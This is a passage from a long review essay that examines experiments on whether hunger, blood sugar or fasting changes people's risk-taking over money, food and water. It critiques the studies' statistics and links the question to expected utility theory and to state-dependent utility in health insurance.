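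The water exponents imply that a thirsty person would choose a 50% chance of 250 ml over a certain 60 ml, and that a sated person would choose the certain 60 ml. Yamada and colleagues' monkeys did the opposite, becoming more cautious as they grew thirstier. A logarithmic function of body water predicts at least the direction of the monkeys' change correctly, but it predicts the wrong direction for these people.

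Levy and colleagues found no sign that deprivation made choices about money more random. But their lotteries, like Fujimoto and Minamimoto's gambles, offered one prize or nothing, so they cannot show whether deprivation changed the utility function or the way people treated the probabilities. Someone with utility x^0.65 who doesn't distort probabilities has the same certainty equivalents as someone with a straight-line utility function who treats a probability p as p^(1/0.65). The second person would treat an even chance as 34% when deprived and 31% when sated.

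Deprivation changed the participants' tastes for food more directly. When deprived, 14% of them chose the food in every trial that offered a choice between a chance of food and 50 cents, compared with 4% when sated. The fitted value of food relative to money rose from 0.20 to 0.26, while that of water hardly changed. This is unsurprising, and no version of expected utility theory forbids a hungry person to pay more for crackers. The shift in attitudes to monetary risk is more interesting but less certain. It was just significant in the pooled data (p = 0.041) and just short of significance when Levy and colleagues compared each person's two sessions (p = 0.069 for the exponents and 0.064 for the share of lotteries).

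### Do hungry people become more alike?

Levy and colleagues put less weight on the average shift than on a pattern among individuals. People who avoided the lotteries when sated tended to accept more of them when deprived, and people who liked the lotteries when sated tended to accept fewer. They conclude that deprivation moves everyone towards the same moderate level of risk aversion.

For money, the best-fitting line predicts the share of lotteries a person chose when deprived as 0.31 + 0.48 × the share they chose when sated. It predicts about 41% for someone who chose 20% of the lotteries when sated, and about 69% for someone who chose 80%. Levy and colleagues also plotted the change in each person's share from sated to deprived against the sated share, and found a negative correlation for every reward.

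Both patterns would appear even if hunger had no effect. People's choices vary from day to day, and an extreme result on one day is probably partly due to chance, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. This is regression to the mean. The article *Regression toward the mean* gives the expected second value as μ + ρ(y − μ) when the two measurements have the same average μ and the same spread, where y is the first value and ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, someone 30 points above the average on the first day should be about 15 points above it on the second.

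The plot of changes adds no independent support, because the sated share is part of both the change and the baseline. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes how this overlap, called mathematical coupling, produces a correlation by itself.

A simple check is to predict sated choices from deprived ones instead. The slopes and t-values that Levy and colleagues report imply that the correlation between the two sessions was about 0.51 for money and 0.60 for both food and water. The slope of the reversed prediction is therefore about 0.55 for money, 0.75 for food and 0.76 for water. All are below 1, so the same reasoning would imply that people also converge when they eat.

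Levy and colleagues anticipated the objection. Regression to the mean doesn't change the spread of the whole group, so a smaller spread in the deprived session would be evidence that the group really converges. This is the right test, and they report a smaller spread for all three rewards (p < 0.001).

But their method cannot support that p-value. They resampled their participants at random 1,000 times, calculated the spread in each resample, and then compared the 1,000 sated figures with the 1,000 deprived ones as though each were a new observation. Researchers choose the number of resamples, and a larger number makes any difference look more certain. Suppose that, in a sample of 55 people, the spread in one session is 93% of the spread in the other. A test statistic calculated this way would be about 1.6 with 10 resamples, 5 with 100 and 16 with 1,000, although the experimental data would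 be the same each time.

*Comparison of two dependent within subject coefficients of variation* describes a sounder method, which dates back to the statisticians Pitman and Morgan. It tests for a correlation between the sums and the differences of the paired measurements, which is zero if the two spreads are equal. Levy and colleagues' published slopes and t-values are enough for an approximate version of this test.

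| Reward | Spread when deprived, as a share of the spread when sated | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 93% | 0.55 |
| Food | 80% | 0.05 |
| Water | 79% | 0.03 |

So there is some evidence that people's choices about food and water became more alike, but almost none that their choices about money did. One possible explanation is that some people who have just eaten don't want 80 candies and may see little reason to gamble for them, while others gamble anyway. Hunger gives everyone a reason to want the candy, but people want money whether or not they are hungry.

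Levy and colleagues also suggest that convergence might explain why share prices in Muslim countries fluctuate less during Ramadan, when many traders fast in daylight. The link is speculative because there is so little sign of convergence over money, and prices can fluctuate less for reasons unrelated to traders' attitudes to risk, such as less trading.

### Two averages that point in opposite directions

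Levy and colleagues say their average result replicates earlier work, and cite the London experiment as showing that people become more risk averse the more a meal satisfies them. That describes the correlation with ghrelin, but on average the London men were less risk averse after eating, while the New York participants were more risk averse. A power function can also reproduce the London certainty equivalents, with an exponent of 0.55 when the men were fasting and 0.60 after the meal.

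| | Symmonds and colleagues | Levy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | About 14 hours without food, water allowed | At least 4 hours without food or drink |
| Riskier option chosen when deprived | 37.4% | 49% (all rewards) |
| Riskier option chosen when fed | 40.2% | 45% (all rewards) |
| Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 30 or nothing, deprived | £8.45 | $10.33 |
| The same, fed | £9.40 | $9.27 |
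| Exponent for money, deprived | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Exponent for money, fed | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The shifts are almost the same size but have opposite signs. Thirst might account for the difference, because the London men could drink water throughout their fast. The size of the meal might also explain it, or the sex of the participants, who were mostly female in New York. Two small effects can also differ in sign by chance, especially when one is of borderline significance.

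Writers who cite the London result tend to describe it as what foraging theory predicts. For example, *Modelling homeostatic influences on human risky choice* (Geysen, Brands and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that people may be more risk averse shortly after a meal, though its own experiment on 37 men found no credible effect of fasting.

### What caution over £30 implies about large bets

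Symmonds and colleagues also write that the influence of the body's energy state on choices about money is "not predicted by normative economic theory". Whether this is an objection to expected utility theory depends on which version they mean. The usual textbook version, which has one fixed utility function of total wealth, fails at these stakes whether or not people have eaten.

A man with £10,000 and a logarithmic utility function would value an even chance of £30 or nothing at about £14.99, one penny less than its average payoff, because £30 hardly changes his wealth. To value it at £8.45, as the fasting men did, he would need a total wealth of only £5.45. To value it at £9.40, as they did after the meal, he would need £7.89, and breakfast does not raise anyone's wealth by 45%.

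A utility function that bends more sharply does not help. Matthew Rabin proved this in 2000 in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, which concludes that the theory is "an utterly implausible explanation for appreciable risk aversion over modest stakes". His reasoning, set out earlier for a gamble to lose 100 or gain 110, also applies to the fasting men.

A man who is indifferent between £8.45 and the toss gains as much utility from the first £8.45 as from the next £21.55. The average pound of the £21.55 therefore adds only 8.45/21.55, or 39%, as much utility as the average pound of the £8.45. If utility is concave, an extra pound is worth at most 39% as much to him when he is £30 richer as it is now. If he would also be indifferent between the same options at any higher level of wealth, an extra pound is worth at most 15% as much when he is £60 richer, at most 6% when he is £90 richer,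 and so on.

The first £30 adds at most 2 × £8.45 = £16.90 of utility, measured at what a pound is worth to this man today. Each further £30 adds at most 39% as much as the one before, so no prize, however large, can add more than 16.90/(1 − 0.392), or £27.80. Because his utility is concave, losing £28 takes away at least £28 on the same measure, so he must refuse an even chance of losing £28 or winning a billion.

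| Chooser | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Loss that no prize could offset at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| London, fasting | £8.45 | £28 |
| London, after the meal | £9.40 | £35 |
| New York, deprived | $10.33 | $44 |
| New York, sated | $9.27 | $34 |

All four conclusions are absurd, and eating changes only how absurd they are. The argument doesn't require the man to be equally cautious at every higher level of wealth. Even if he would make the same choice only until he was £300 richer, an extra pound would by then be worth less than a ten-thousandth of a pound today. A further £1 million would add at most £86 at today's value, and he would refuse to risk losing £114 for a chance to win £1 million.

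In a companion essay, Rabin cites Hansson's earlier example of a person with an exponential utility function who is indifferent between $7 and an even chance of $0 or $21. This implies that the person would prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 38% chance of winning, even if the prize were unlimited.

Giving up the independence axiom would not necessarily solve the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop expected utility. The four choosers contradict the claim that a fixed utility function of total holdings governs small bets, and they do so whether hungry or fed. The gap between £8.45 and £14.99 existed before the meal, which narrowed it by 95p.

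Cox and Sadiraj pointed out that a utility function of the amount gained avoids the absurdity, and a power function with an exponent of 0.6 is one such function. Hunger appears to change this function. If the shifts are real, the results are therefore evidence against a single fixed function of the amount gained, but not against the axioms of expected utility theory.

### When the money is spent

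For food and water, an economist can account for the shift without supposing that tastes have changed, by counting a drink taken when thirsty as a different outcome from one taken when not thirsty. The New York participants knew they would have to stay in the laboratory for two hours after choosing, with nothing to eat or drink except what they had won, so their hunger and thirst were part of the outcomes they were choosing between.

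That defence doesn't work for money, because people spend it later. The New York participants received $40 for each session on top of their winnings, and could not leave until the two hours were over. A hungry participant could then buy lunch whether or not the money lottery had paid. The winnings would go towards purchases over the following days, so that morning's hunger would not change what they were worth.

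The London experiment shows this more clearly. Every session included the same meal at the same time, and the men stayed for blood tests until two hours after it. A man who chose between lotteries while fasting would therefore have eaten 2,066 kilocalories before he could spend any prize money, just like a man who chose after the meal. The possible outcomes were the same on both mornings, in both wealth and fullness.

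If hunger did shift the men's choices, they ranked the same outcomes differently on different occasions, which contradicts the claim that preferences do not change over time. Counting hunger at the moment of choosing as part of the outcome could save the claim, but a person who has since eaten no longer has that hunger, and including every passing feeling of the chooser would make the claim true by definition. It is more natural to say that hunger affects how people choose, perhaps through their mood or how they treat the odds, or that hungry people misjudge what they will want later.

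How far we can trust the premise depends partly on how people were paid. At the end, Levy and colleagues drew one trial of each type at random and paid it out. This method relies on the independence axiom. Each choice about money alone had a 1 in 150 chance of being paid, and otherwise another choice decided the winnings. Someone who satisfies independence ignores the 149 in 150 chance that another trial is drawn, because what they get then doesn't depend on the option they pick now, and so chooses as if the trial were certain to count. If hunger made people violate the axiom, their answers might not reveal what they would choose in a single real gamble.

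Symmonds and colleagues do not say in their main text whether the men received any of the prizes. If the men received none, the experiment measured what they said they would choose, and a shift of five or six answers in 200 is weaker evidence about their preferences.

The money pump argument also applies again when the prizes are money, because a person can keep a lottery ticket through a meal, whereas a monkey drinks its winnings at once. The London figures imply that a fasting man would sell a ticket with an even chance of winning £30 for £8.50, then pay £9.35 to get it back after eating, which would leave him with the same ticket and 85p less. With the New York figures, a trader would instead pay people $9.30 for a ticket after they had eaten and sell it back to them for $10.30 when they were hungry.

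Neither experiment offered such trades, and the figures are averages, not any one person's buying and selling prices. A person who knew about the effect could also avoid the loss by refusing to trade tickets before lunch. But the money pump shows why a shift in risk-taking over money is harder to defend as rational than one over water.

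## Later human experiments on learned gambles, blood sugar and earnings targets

The London and New York participants read the odds of each gamble, whereas the juncos and mice had to learn them by choosing. People often treat learned odds differently from stated ones, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap. Van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (*Gambling on an empty stomach*, 2023) therefore tested the same people on both kinds of gamble, once hungry and once fed.

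### Stated odds and learned odds

Thirty-two healthy adults, 20 of them women, came to an Oxford laboratory twice, about a week apart and in counterbalanced order. For one visit they fasted for about 14 hours, starting at 8 p.m. the night before. For the other they ate a full breakfast within an hour of arriving.

In the first task, participants saw the odds and prizes of ten gambles, each shown eight times. Two gambles tested their attitude to risk directly. One offered a choice between a certain win and an even-odds gamble with the same average, and the other offered the same choice with losses.

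In the second task, participants chose between symbols and had to learn how many points each one gave. Two symbols averaged 65 points and two averaged 35. Within each pair, one symbol's rewards varied little (a standard deviation of 5 points) and the other's varied a lot (20 points). Participants saw their reward after every choice in both tasks, and the researchers converted points into a cash bonus.

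With stated odds, people were cautious about wins and gambled over losses. With learned odds, they preferred the more variable of two symbols when both averaged 65 points and avoided it when both averaged 35. Hunger weakened these learned preferences (p < 0.007), mainly because hungry people chose the variable 65-point symbol less often (p = 0.010). They also chose the variable 35-point symbol more often, but this change was not significant (p = 0.32). With stated odds, hunger had no significant effect on preferences, although hungry participants took longer to decide.

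Van Swieten and colleagues conclude that hunger affects risk-taking when the odds are learned but not when they are stated. But they report no direct comparison of the two tasks, and a significant result in only one task does not show that the tasks differ. Their statistics imply an effect of about 0.51 standard deviations for learned odds and 0.22 for stated odds, each with a standard error of about 0.18. If both effects are in the same direction, the difference between them is only slightly larger than its own standard error.

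Learned odds also make the results harder to interpret, because the axioms of expected utility theory concern lotteries with known probabilities. When people have to estimate what an option pays, hunger could change their choices by changing their estimates, without changing their utility function.

The participants' ratings suggest this may have happened. After each block, they marked the lowest and highest reward they thought each symbol gave. They overrated the average of the variable 65-point symbol relative to the steady one and underrated that of the variable 35-point symbol, but these errors were smaller when they were hungry. If hunger corrected their beliefs, the result is consistent even with a fixed utility function of the amount gained. But their choices may instead have influenced their ratings, since people may rate an option highly because they like it.

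Van Swieten and colleagues say that hunger made people more "rational" because their choices depended more on the average reward. That description is fair if the fed participants had misjudged the averages. If they instead liked variable rewards around 65 points, their choices were consistent with expected utility theory.

### Better than expected, so worth a gamble

To explain the result, van Swieten and colleagues used a model that Moeller and colleagues published in 2021. In the model, dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, rises when a person is offered options that are better than expected, and this rise makes the person more willing to take risks.

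The learner keeps two estimates for each symbol, its average reward Q and its spread S. After a reward r, both estimates move part of the way towards the new evidence:

Q becomes Q + α(r − Q)

S becomes S + a(|r − Q| − S)

Here α and a are learning rates between 0 and 1. The value of a symbol is then

U = Q + γ₀S + γ₁δS,

where δ is the average Q of the two symbols on the screen minus the average Q of all four. The number γ₀ is a general taste for risk, and γ₁ measures how strongly a good or bad pair changes that taste. The higher a symbol's U, the more likely the person is to choose it.

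Once the learner knows the symbols, δ is 65 − 50 = 15 for the good pair and −15 for the bad pair. The spread S is about 16 points for a variable symbol and 4 for a steady one. Suppose γ₀ is zero and γ₁ is 0.02.

| Pair | Value of the variable symbol | Value of the steady symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of 65 | 69.8 | 66.2 |
| Averages of 35 | 30.2 | 33.8 |

The learner chooses the gamble in the good pair and the safe option in the bad pair. Halving γ₁ halves the gap in each row from 3.6 points to 1.8, which brings the choices closer to indifference.

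Hunger lowered the fitted γ₁ (p = 0.02) and slowed the learning of spread. Both changes reduce the difference between variable and steady symbols. Hunger did not detectably change γ₀ or the randomness of choices.

The researchers did not measure dopamine, so the evidence for its role comes from other studies. Drugs that raise dopamine make people take more risks. Ghrelin, the hormone that rises with hunger, activates dopamine neurons. On the simplest reading, hungry people should therefore have a higher γ₀ and take more risks everywhere, which these participants did not do.

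Van Swieten and colleagues also think their results fit the energy budget rule, under which a hungry animal should gamble when its options are poor and play safe when they are good. But the participants' increased gambling on the poor pair, the rule's best-known prediction, was the part that was not significant.

Giving people ghrelin isolates the hormone's effects from the rest of hunger. *Ghrelin decreases sensitivity to negative feedback and increases prediction-error related caudate activity* reports that 30 volunteers, given ghrelin infusions while learning which choices earned money, became less sensitive to punishment (p = 0.021) but no more or less sensitive to reward. *A randomized controlled experimental medicine study of ghrelin in value-based decision making*, also with 30 people, found that ghrelin weakened loss aversion. Van Swieten's learned gambles offered only gains, so they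 could not reveal a change in loss aversion. The stated gambles, which included losses, showed no effect of hunger.

### Why did earlier experiments find a shift?

Van Swieten and colleagues suggest reasons why hunger changed choices between stated gambles in earlier studies but not in theirs. The earlier participants did not see the results of their choices, mostly chose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, and did not face the same few gambles repeatedly.

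Geysen and colleagues used the first two of these features and still found no credible effect. Their 37 men chose between a certain €20 and a chance of winning between €20.50 and €80, without seeing the results. The men had last eaten about eight and a half hours before one session and two and a half hours before the other. The median share of gambles they accepted was 39% when fasting and 45% when fed, the opposite direction from the New York result. The data were about three times as probable if fasting had no effect as if it had one.

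That is modest evidence for no effect, and the experiment was less sensitive than Geysen and colleagues suggest. They calculate that 33 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.35 with 80% power. If 0.35 is the usual standardised difference between a person's two sessions, 33 people would give only about 50% power, and 80% power would require about 66. They also registered their analysis plan only after collecting the data.

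Geysen and colleagues think hunger and ghrelin may affect risk-taking only when people have to learn the odds. That would explain the null results when the odds were stated, but not the New York shift.

### Blood sugar and gambles for sweets

Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist (2020), in *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, pooled 20 effects from 11 earlier articles and two experiments of their own. They expressed each effect as a correlation, positive if people with low blood sugar took more risks.

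| Decisions about | Effects | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 7 | 0.135 | 0.048 to 0.222 |
| Other things, mostly money | 13 | −0.049 | −0.142 to 0.044 |

The correlation for food corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations between hungry and fed people. Results varied among the food studies about as much as sampling error alone would produce. In the other studies, sampling error did not account for 42% of the variation. The average across all 20 effects was close to zero.

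The two largest food effects come from experiments that differ from the rest. In one, researchers tempted people with food, which Orquin and colleagues suggest may lower blood sugar. In the other, people could cheat for a larger reward at the risk of getting caught. Without these two effects, the average calculated from the published figures is about 0.08, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.18.

The averages also depend on a correction that Orquin and colleagues applied to studies that measured hunger or withheld food instead of measuring blood sugar. They enlarged the effects in these studies to allow for the imperfect measure. This makes sense if blood sugar changes risk-taking, but if hunger itself does, the studies didn't need the correction and it inflates their results.

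The researchers found no sign of publication bias (p = 0.14 for food) using Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. But with seven effects, the test is too weak to rule out bias.

Their own experiments show that blood sugar can rise without clearly reducing hunger. After four hours without food, participants drank either Sprite or Sprite Zero without knowing which. The sugar raised blood glucose from 4.9 to 6.4 millimoles per litre in the experiment that measured it, but hunger ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

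In that experiment, 150 people chose between pairs of gambles that averaged zero but differed in variance. The prizes were M&M's in half the choices and vouchers for an electronics shop in the other half. The Sprite Zero group took the riskier gamble in 56% of choices about sweets and 54% of those about vouchers, compared with 50% and 51% for the Sprite group. The overall effect of sugar was not significant (p = 0.093), and the model that predicted choices best included no separate effect for food. The researchers removed 12 people from the Sprite Zero group because their blood sugar was high. This weakens the comparison between randomly assigned groups, though the results held in checks that included them.

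In the other experiment, people said how much they would pay for snacks and toiletries, some of which carried a small risk of an allergic reaction. The risk reduced the average offer for a snack by 0.80 Danish kroner in both groups. Orquin and colleagues infer that hungry people may gamble for a bigger meal without becoming willing to eat unsafe food.

They consider the energy budget rule the best explanation, because it predicts more risk-taking over food and makes no prediction about money. But they had to treat low blood sugar as a negative energy budget, and a healthy person who has missed one meal is not close to starving. The data therefore support at most a general link between need and risk-taking.

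A broader review, Orquin and Kurzban's *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (2016), had also found that blood sugar affects decisions about food differently from other decisions. Low blood sugar made people rely more on intuition, for example, but only in decisions unrelated to food.

### Curved utility or distorted odds?

Neither the New York gambles nor the meta-analysis shows whether hunger changes the utility function or the way people treat probabilities. Ashton, Kemel and Nebout-Javal (2018) designed an experiment to separate the two in *Hunger Games II*. At Berkeley, 106 people who had fasted for at least three hours had either a high-protein drink or water, then divided money between two options.

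Suppose one option is a certain $10 and the other an even chance of $25 or nothing. Someone who puts 40% into the certain option and the rest into the gamble ends up with either $19 or $4. The researchers varied the prizes at even odds to estimate the curvature of the utility function, u(x) = x^α. They varied the chance of winning $50 from 5% to 90% to estimate how people weight probabilities, using w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). When γ is 1, people weight probabilities at their actual values. When γ is below 1, they overweight small chances and underweight large ones.

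| | After the protein drink | After water |
|---|---|---|
| Utility exponent α | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| Probability parameter γ | 0.571 | 0.547 |
| Weight on a 10% chance | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| Weight on a 50% chance | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| Weight on a 90% chance | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| Certainty equivalent of an even chance of $30 | $11.99 | $11.86 |

These figures are for women who had not done a tiring arithmetic task first. Hunger hardly changed the utility function and slightly increased the distortion of probabilities. Both effects make people more cautious about the even chance of $30, but by only 13 cents. In New York, the change was about a dollar in the opposite direction.

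If the model is right, the participants violated the independence axiom whether or not they were hungry, because γ was far below 1 in both groups. Hunger would then have had only a minor influence on the violation. The experiment included four versions of the Allais paradox, a classic test of that axiom, but the 2018 presentation does not include their results.

Ashton and colleagues report highly significant effects of hunger, with standard errors of 0.001 or less. Those errors are implausibly small for a comparison between groups of about 50 people whose attitudes to risk differ widely. The researchers say they may need a larger sample, and that they assigned whole sessions, not individuals, to the drink or water.

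In a later conference abstract, from 2024, Ashton, Kemel and Nebout make two statements that are hard to reconcile: that hunger has a limited impact on the utility function, and that hungry participants' utility function has significantly more curvature.

### Fasting for Ramadan

Many Muslims neither eat nor drink in daylight during the month of Ramadan, so researchers can study far more fasting people than would come to a laboratory. *From self-deprivation to cooperation* (Salari Rad, 2023) reports four studies in which people took fewer risks while fasting or during Ramadan.

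In the largest study, 283 people answered the same questions in the last two weeks of Ramadan 2020 and again in June. They also inflated virtual balloons, earning a point for each pump but losing the balloon's points if it burst. During Ramadan, they stopped pumping earlier and described themselves as less willing to take risks. The combined difference was about 0.19 standard deviations.

Salari Rad could not assign people to fast, and everyone took the Ramadan survey first, so people may have pumped more the second time because they knew the game. About 30% of the first group did not return. The first survey also fell in the early months of the Covid pandemic, when people had other reasons for caution. Hunger had no significant effect in the analyses, so the difference may come from the religious month and its habits of restraint. An earlier study in the series compared people who always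 fast in Ramadan, some of whom happened to play during the day's fast and others after it. The fasting players stopped after 6.7 pumps on average and the others after 7.5, but time of day could explain that gap.

Appetite-reducing drugs could offer another test. *Computational phenotyping of effort-based decision-making in type-2 diabetes on and off semaglutide* compared people who did and did not take one such drug, and found no difference in how much effort they would make for a reward. But choices about effort are not choices about risk, and one group may have been more severely ill than the other. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* tested 70 people's choices about food, delayed rewards and generosity, once when they were hungry and once when they were fed, but included no gambles.

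### Taking risks in a poor environment, without hunger

People's risk-taking can change in much the same way even when their hunger does not. In two online experiments in *Foraging in a non-foraging task* (Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024), participants repeatedly chose between a certain 10 points and a gamble for more, with the odds and prize shown on the screen. In some blocks most gambles had poor odds, and in others most had good odds. The researchers did not tell participants about this difference, and they compared only choices about gambles that appeared in every type of block.

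In the first block of one experiment, people accepted 66% of these gambles in the poor environment and 51% in the rich one. In the other experiment, they accepted 58% and 53%. Acceptance also depended on the earlier environment. In the first experiment, people in a rich block accepted 57% of the gambles if they had come from a poor block, but 51% if they had started in the rich one.

Mochizuki and colleagues explain this with a survival target. They simulated players who had to collect 850, 1,000 or 1,150 points in 60 trials to survive, and found that the best attitude to risk moved towards gambling as the target rose or the environment got worse. Their real participants had no target. In an earlier experiment by Kolling and colleagues, people kept their winnings from eight choices only if the total reached a target, and they took more risks the further they were behind.

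When players have a target, such behaviour maximises expected utility. A player who needs 20 more points on the last choice gets nothing from a certain 10, so even a 30% chance of 25 is better. Mochizuki and colleagues present survival as an alternative to utility maximisation, but their simulated players maximise expected utility, like the birds in the energy budget rule.

A simpler explanation fits the real players' choices. Someone who cares about a target should attend to the points collected so far, but when the researchers simulated choices from their statistical model, they could reproduce the pattern without the accumulated points. They could not reproduce it without comparing a gamble's odds with the average for the block, and that average with the previous block's. A 50% chance may look attractive among 40% chances and unattractive among 60% chances. The dopamine model contains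 a similar comparison, since δ measures how a pair of symbols compares with the average.

The difference of 15 percentage points in the first experiment is larger than any effect of fasting on choices between stated gambles for money. A large shift in risk-taking therefore does not require a change in bodily state. This is a problem for experiments that make animals hungry by giving them food more slowly, as Caraco did with juncos, because the environment gets poorer as the bird gets hungrier. The experiment that cooled the juncos avoids this problem, as do human experiments that offer the same gambles before and after a meal.

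### The size of the human effect

Four experiments with stated odds report how often people chose the riskier option.

| Experiment | Prize | Hungry, or low blood sugar | Fed, or raised blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmonds and colleagues, 19 people | Money | 37.4% | 40.2% |
| Levy and colleagues, 55 people | Money, food and water | 49% | 45% |
| Geysen and colleagues, 37 people | Money | 39% | 45% |
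| Orquin and colleagues, 150 people | Vouchers | 54% | 51% |
| Orquin and colleagues, 150 people | Sweets | 56% | 50% |

For money and vouchers, the differences are a few percentage points and go both ways. The meta-analysis suggests an average effect between about −0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations, so even the direction is uncertain. Hunger may make some people take more risk and others less, or it may have very little effect and the differences may be mostly noise.

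The evidence that hungry people gamble more for food is stronger than the evidence that they gamble differently for money, though it weakens without the studies of temptation and cheating. The finding is also easier to reconcile with stable preferences, since a bag of sweets is worth something different to a hungry person. If hunger changed how people gamble for money they will spend after lunch, that would contradict the claim that preferences do not change over time, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

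An experiment that tested each person both hungry and fed would need about 200 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power. Of the studies that tested people twice, only Salari Rad's largest had that many, and its participants chose whether to fast.

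## Illness, insurance and how economists let utility depend on the body

It is uncertain whether hunger changes how people gamble for money, but economists have long accepted that illness can change what money is worth. Since the 1970s Richard Zeckhauser, Kenneth Arrow and others have analysed health insurance with one utility function for good health and another for bad, and they regard this as ordinary expected utility theory. For someone who falls ill with probability p, the formula is

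EU = (1 − p)U(income when healthy) + pV(income when ill),

where U is the utility of money in good health and V its utility in illness.

In this formula, illness is a bodily state and also a state of nature, because people buying insurance don't yet know whether they will fall ill. Hunger in the laboratory is only a bodily state, because participants are already hungry or fed when they choose.

The amount of insurance a person should buy depends on how illness affects marginal utility, the value of one more pound. If illness in effect makes a person poorer, an extra pound is worth more to them. If it makes the things money buys, such as travel, less enjoyable, an extra pound is worth less.

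### The price of a more dangerous job

Viscusi and Evans (1990), in *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, estimated this effect from a 1982 survey of American chemical workers. Each worker read a warning label for a chemical that would supposedly replace the one they worked with. Among the 249 workers who thought the new chemical more dangerous, the average estimate of the yearly chance of injury rose from 8.4% to 24.9%. On average, these workers said they would need a 17.3% raise to accept the risk.

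If a worker's answer is accurate, the old job and the new job with the raise have the same expected utility. Viscusi and Evans knew each worker's pay and could calculate what workers' compensation would pay after an injury, usually a little under two thirds of earnings. They could not work out the whole of U and V from one answer per worker. But because pay, risks and compensation differed between workers, they could estimate how much an extra dollar is worth after an injury, compared with an extra dollar in good health.

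| Label | Value of an extra dollar when injured (healthy = 1) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| TNT | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Asbestos | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Chloroacetophenone, an eye irritant | 2.52 | 0.56 |

Viscusi and Evans conclude that an injury significantly lowers the value of extra money, except for the eye irritant. Their standard errors support this for asbestos, barely support it for the whole sample, and don't support it for TNT, where the estimate is less than one standard error below 1.

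Viscusi and Evans also fitted logarithmic functions, U = a ln Y for healthy workers and V = ln Y for injured ones, where Y is weekly income. They estimated a at 1.077, so an extra dollar is worth 1/1.077, or 93%, as much after an injury. The standard error was only 0.008, but this precision is misleading. As they acknowledge, a reflects both how much workers dislike being injured and how much money is worth to them afterwards. If workers demand a raise for extra risk, the estimate will be above 1 whether or not an injury changes the value of money. The estimate also depends on the unit of time, and measuring the same incomes by the year changes the 93% to roughly 96%.

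The eye irritant is the closest case to hunger, because its effects are temporary. The estimate of 2.52 suggests that workers thought of sore eyes as being like a loss of money. *Estimation of State-Dependent Utility Functions Using Survey Data* (1991), Viscusi and Evans's later paper on minor injuries, reached a similar conclusion for all but one of the temporary health effects. If a missed lunch is also like a small loss of money, it cannot explain the shifts in the London and New York experiments, because a small change in total wealth should hardly affect bets of £30.

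Chronic illness seems to reduce the value of extra money. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health*, used a long-running American survey that follows people through late middle age and old age. They used reported happiness as a proxy for utility and tested whether new illnesses reduced it more for rich people than for poor people. For example, if poor and rich people scored 60 and 80 when healthy, but 55 and 71 when ill, the extra consumption of the rich would add 20 points in health but only 16 in illness, a fifth less. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases lowers the marginal utility of consumption by 10% to 25%.

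This method avoids hypothetical questions about pay, but it uses happiness scores, while the utility function in expected utility theory comes from choices between lotteries. The estimate changes if people who are ill use the scale differently, or if a step from 60 to 70 means more than a step from 70 to 80.

### Buying less than full cover

Suppose a woman earns £38,000 a year if she is healthy and nothing if she falls ill, which has a probability of 20%. Her utility from income Y is ln Y when she is healthy and 0.75 ln Y when she is ill, so an extra pound is worth a quarter less to her in illness than in health at the same income. She can buy insurance at a fair price. Each £1 of premium, which she pays only if she stays healthy, buys £4 of benefit if she falls ill.

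| Choice | Income when healthy | Income when ill | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | £30,400 | £30,400 | 9.806 |
| Partial cover | £32,000 | £24,000 | 9.812 |

With full cover she has the same income whether she is well or ill, but a pound is worth only 0.75 as much to her when she is ill. If she gives up £4 of income when ill, she saves £1 of premium when well. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 4 × 0.75 = 0.6, so she should reduce her cover. She should stop when a pound is worth the same to her in both conditions, with an income of £32,000 when well and £24,000 when ill. She would need about £180 more a year for full cover to be as good for her.

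Suppose a person is risk averse in both health and illness and maximises expected utility, but values extra money less when she is ill. She will not insure fully, even at a fair price. If illness instead made extra money more valuable to her, for example because she needed paid help at home, she would buy more than full cover.

Viscusi and Evans used their logarithmic estimate to calculate the best level of workers' compensation. They found that it should replace 85% of earnings if insurance is fairly priced, and 68% if every dollar of benefit costs $1.25 in premiums. More than half of the gap between 85% and 100% comes from the premium, although they attribute the gap to the lower value of money after an injury. If an injury did not change the value of money (a = 1), their formula would give 91.5%. This would be full cover, because the premium would reduce the healthy worker's income to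 the same level. The lower value of money after an injury accounts for only the other six points or so.

### Choices that fit more than one belief

The woman correctly believes that her chance of illness is 20%, and she buys less cover because money is worth less to her when she is ill. Suppose an insurer sees her purchase but does not know her beliefs. If it assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in health and illness, it will infer that she puts her chance of illness at 15.8%. An actuary who knows the true figure may then wrongly conclude that she is too optimistic.

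This difficulty affects the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries specify the probabilities, but Savage wanted to derive probabilities as well as utilities from choices, using which events a person prefers to bet on. Two of his axioms require tastes to be the same in every state of nature. Someone who prefers £10 to £5 must still prefer it if they suppose that any event they think possible has happened. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than if it stays dry must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is £100.

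The woman satisfies both axioms, because she ranks any two sums of money in the same way whether she is healthy or ill. The axioms compare outcomes within a state, so they cannot detect that every pound is worth a quarter less in one of them. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general proof in one line. If p(s) is the probability of state s and u(x) the utility of outcome x, then for any other probabilities q(s), as long as no probability is zero,

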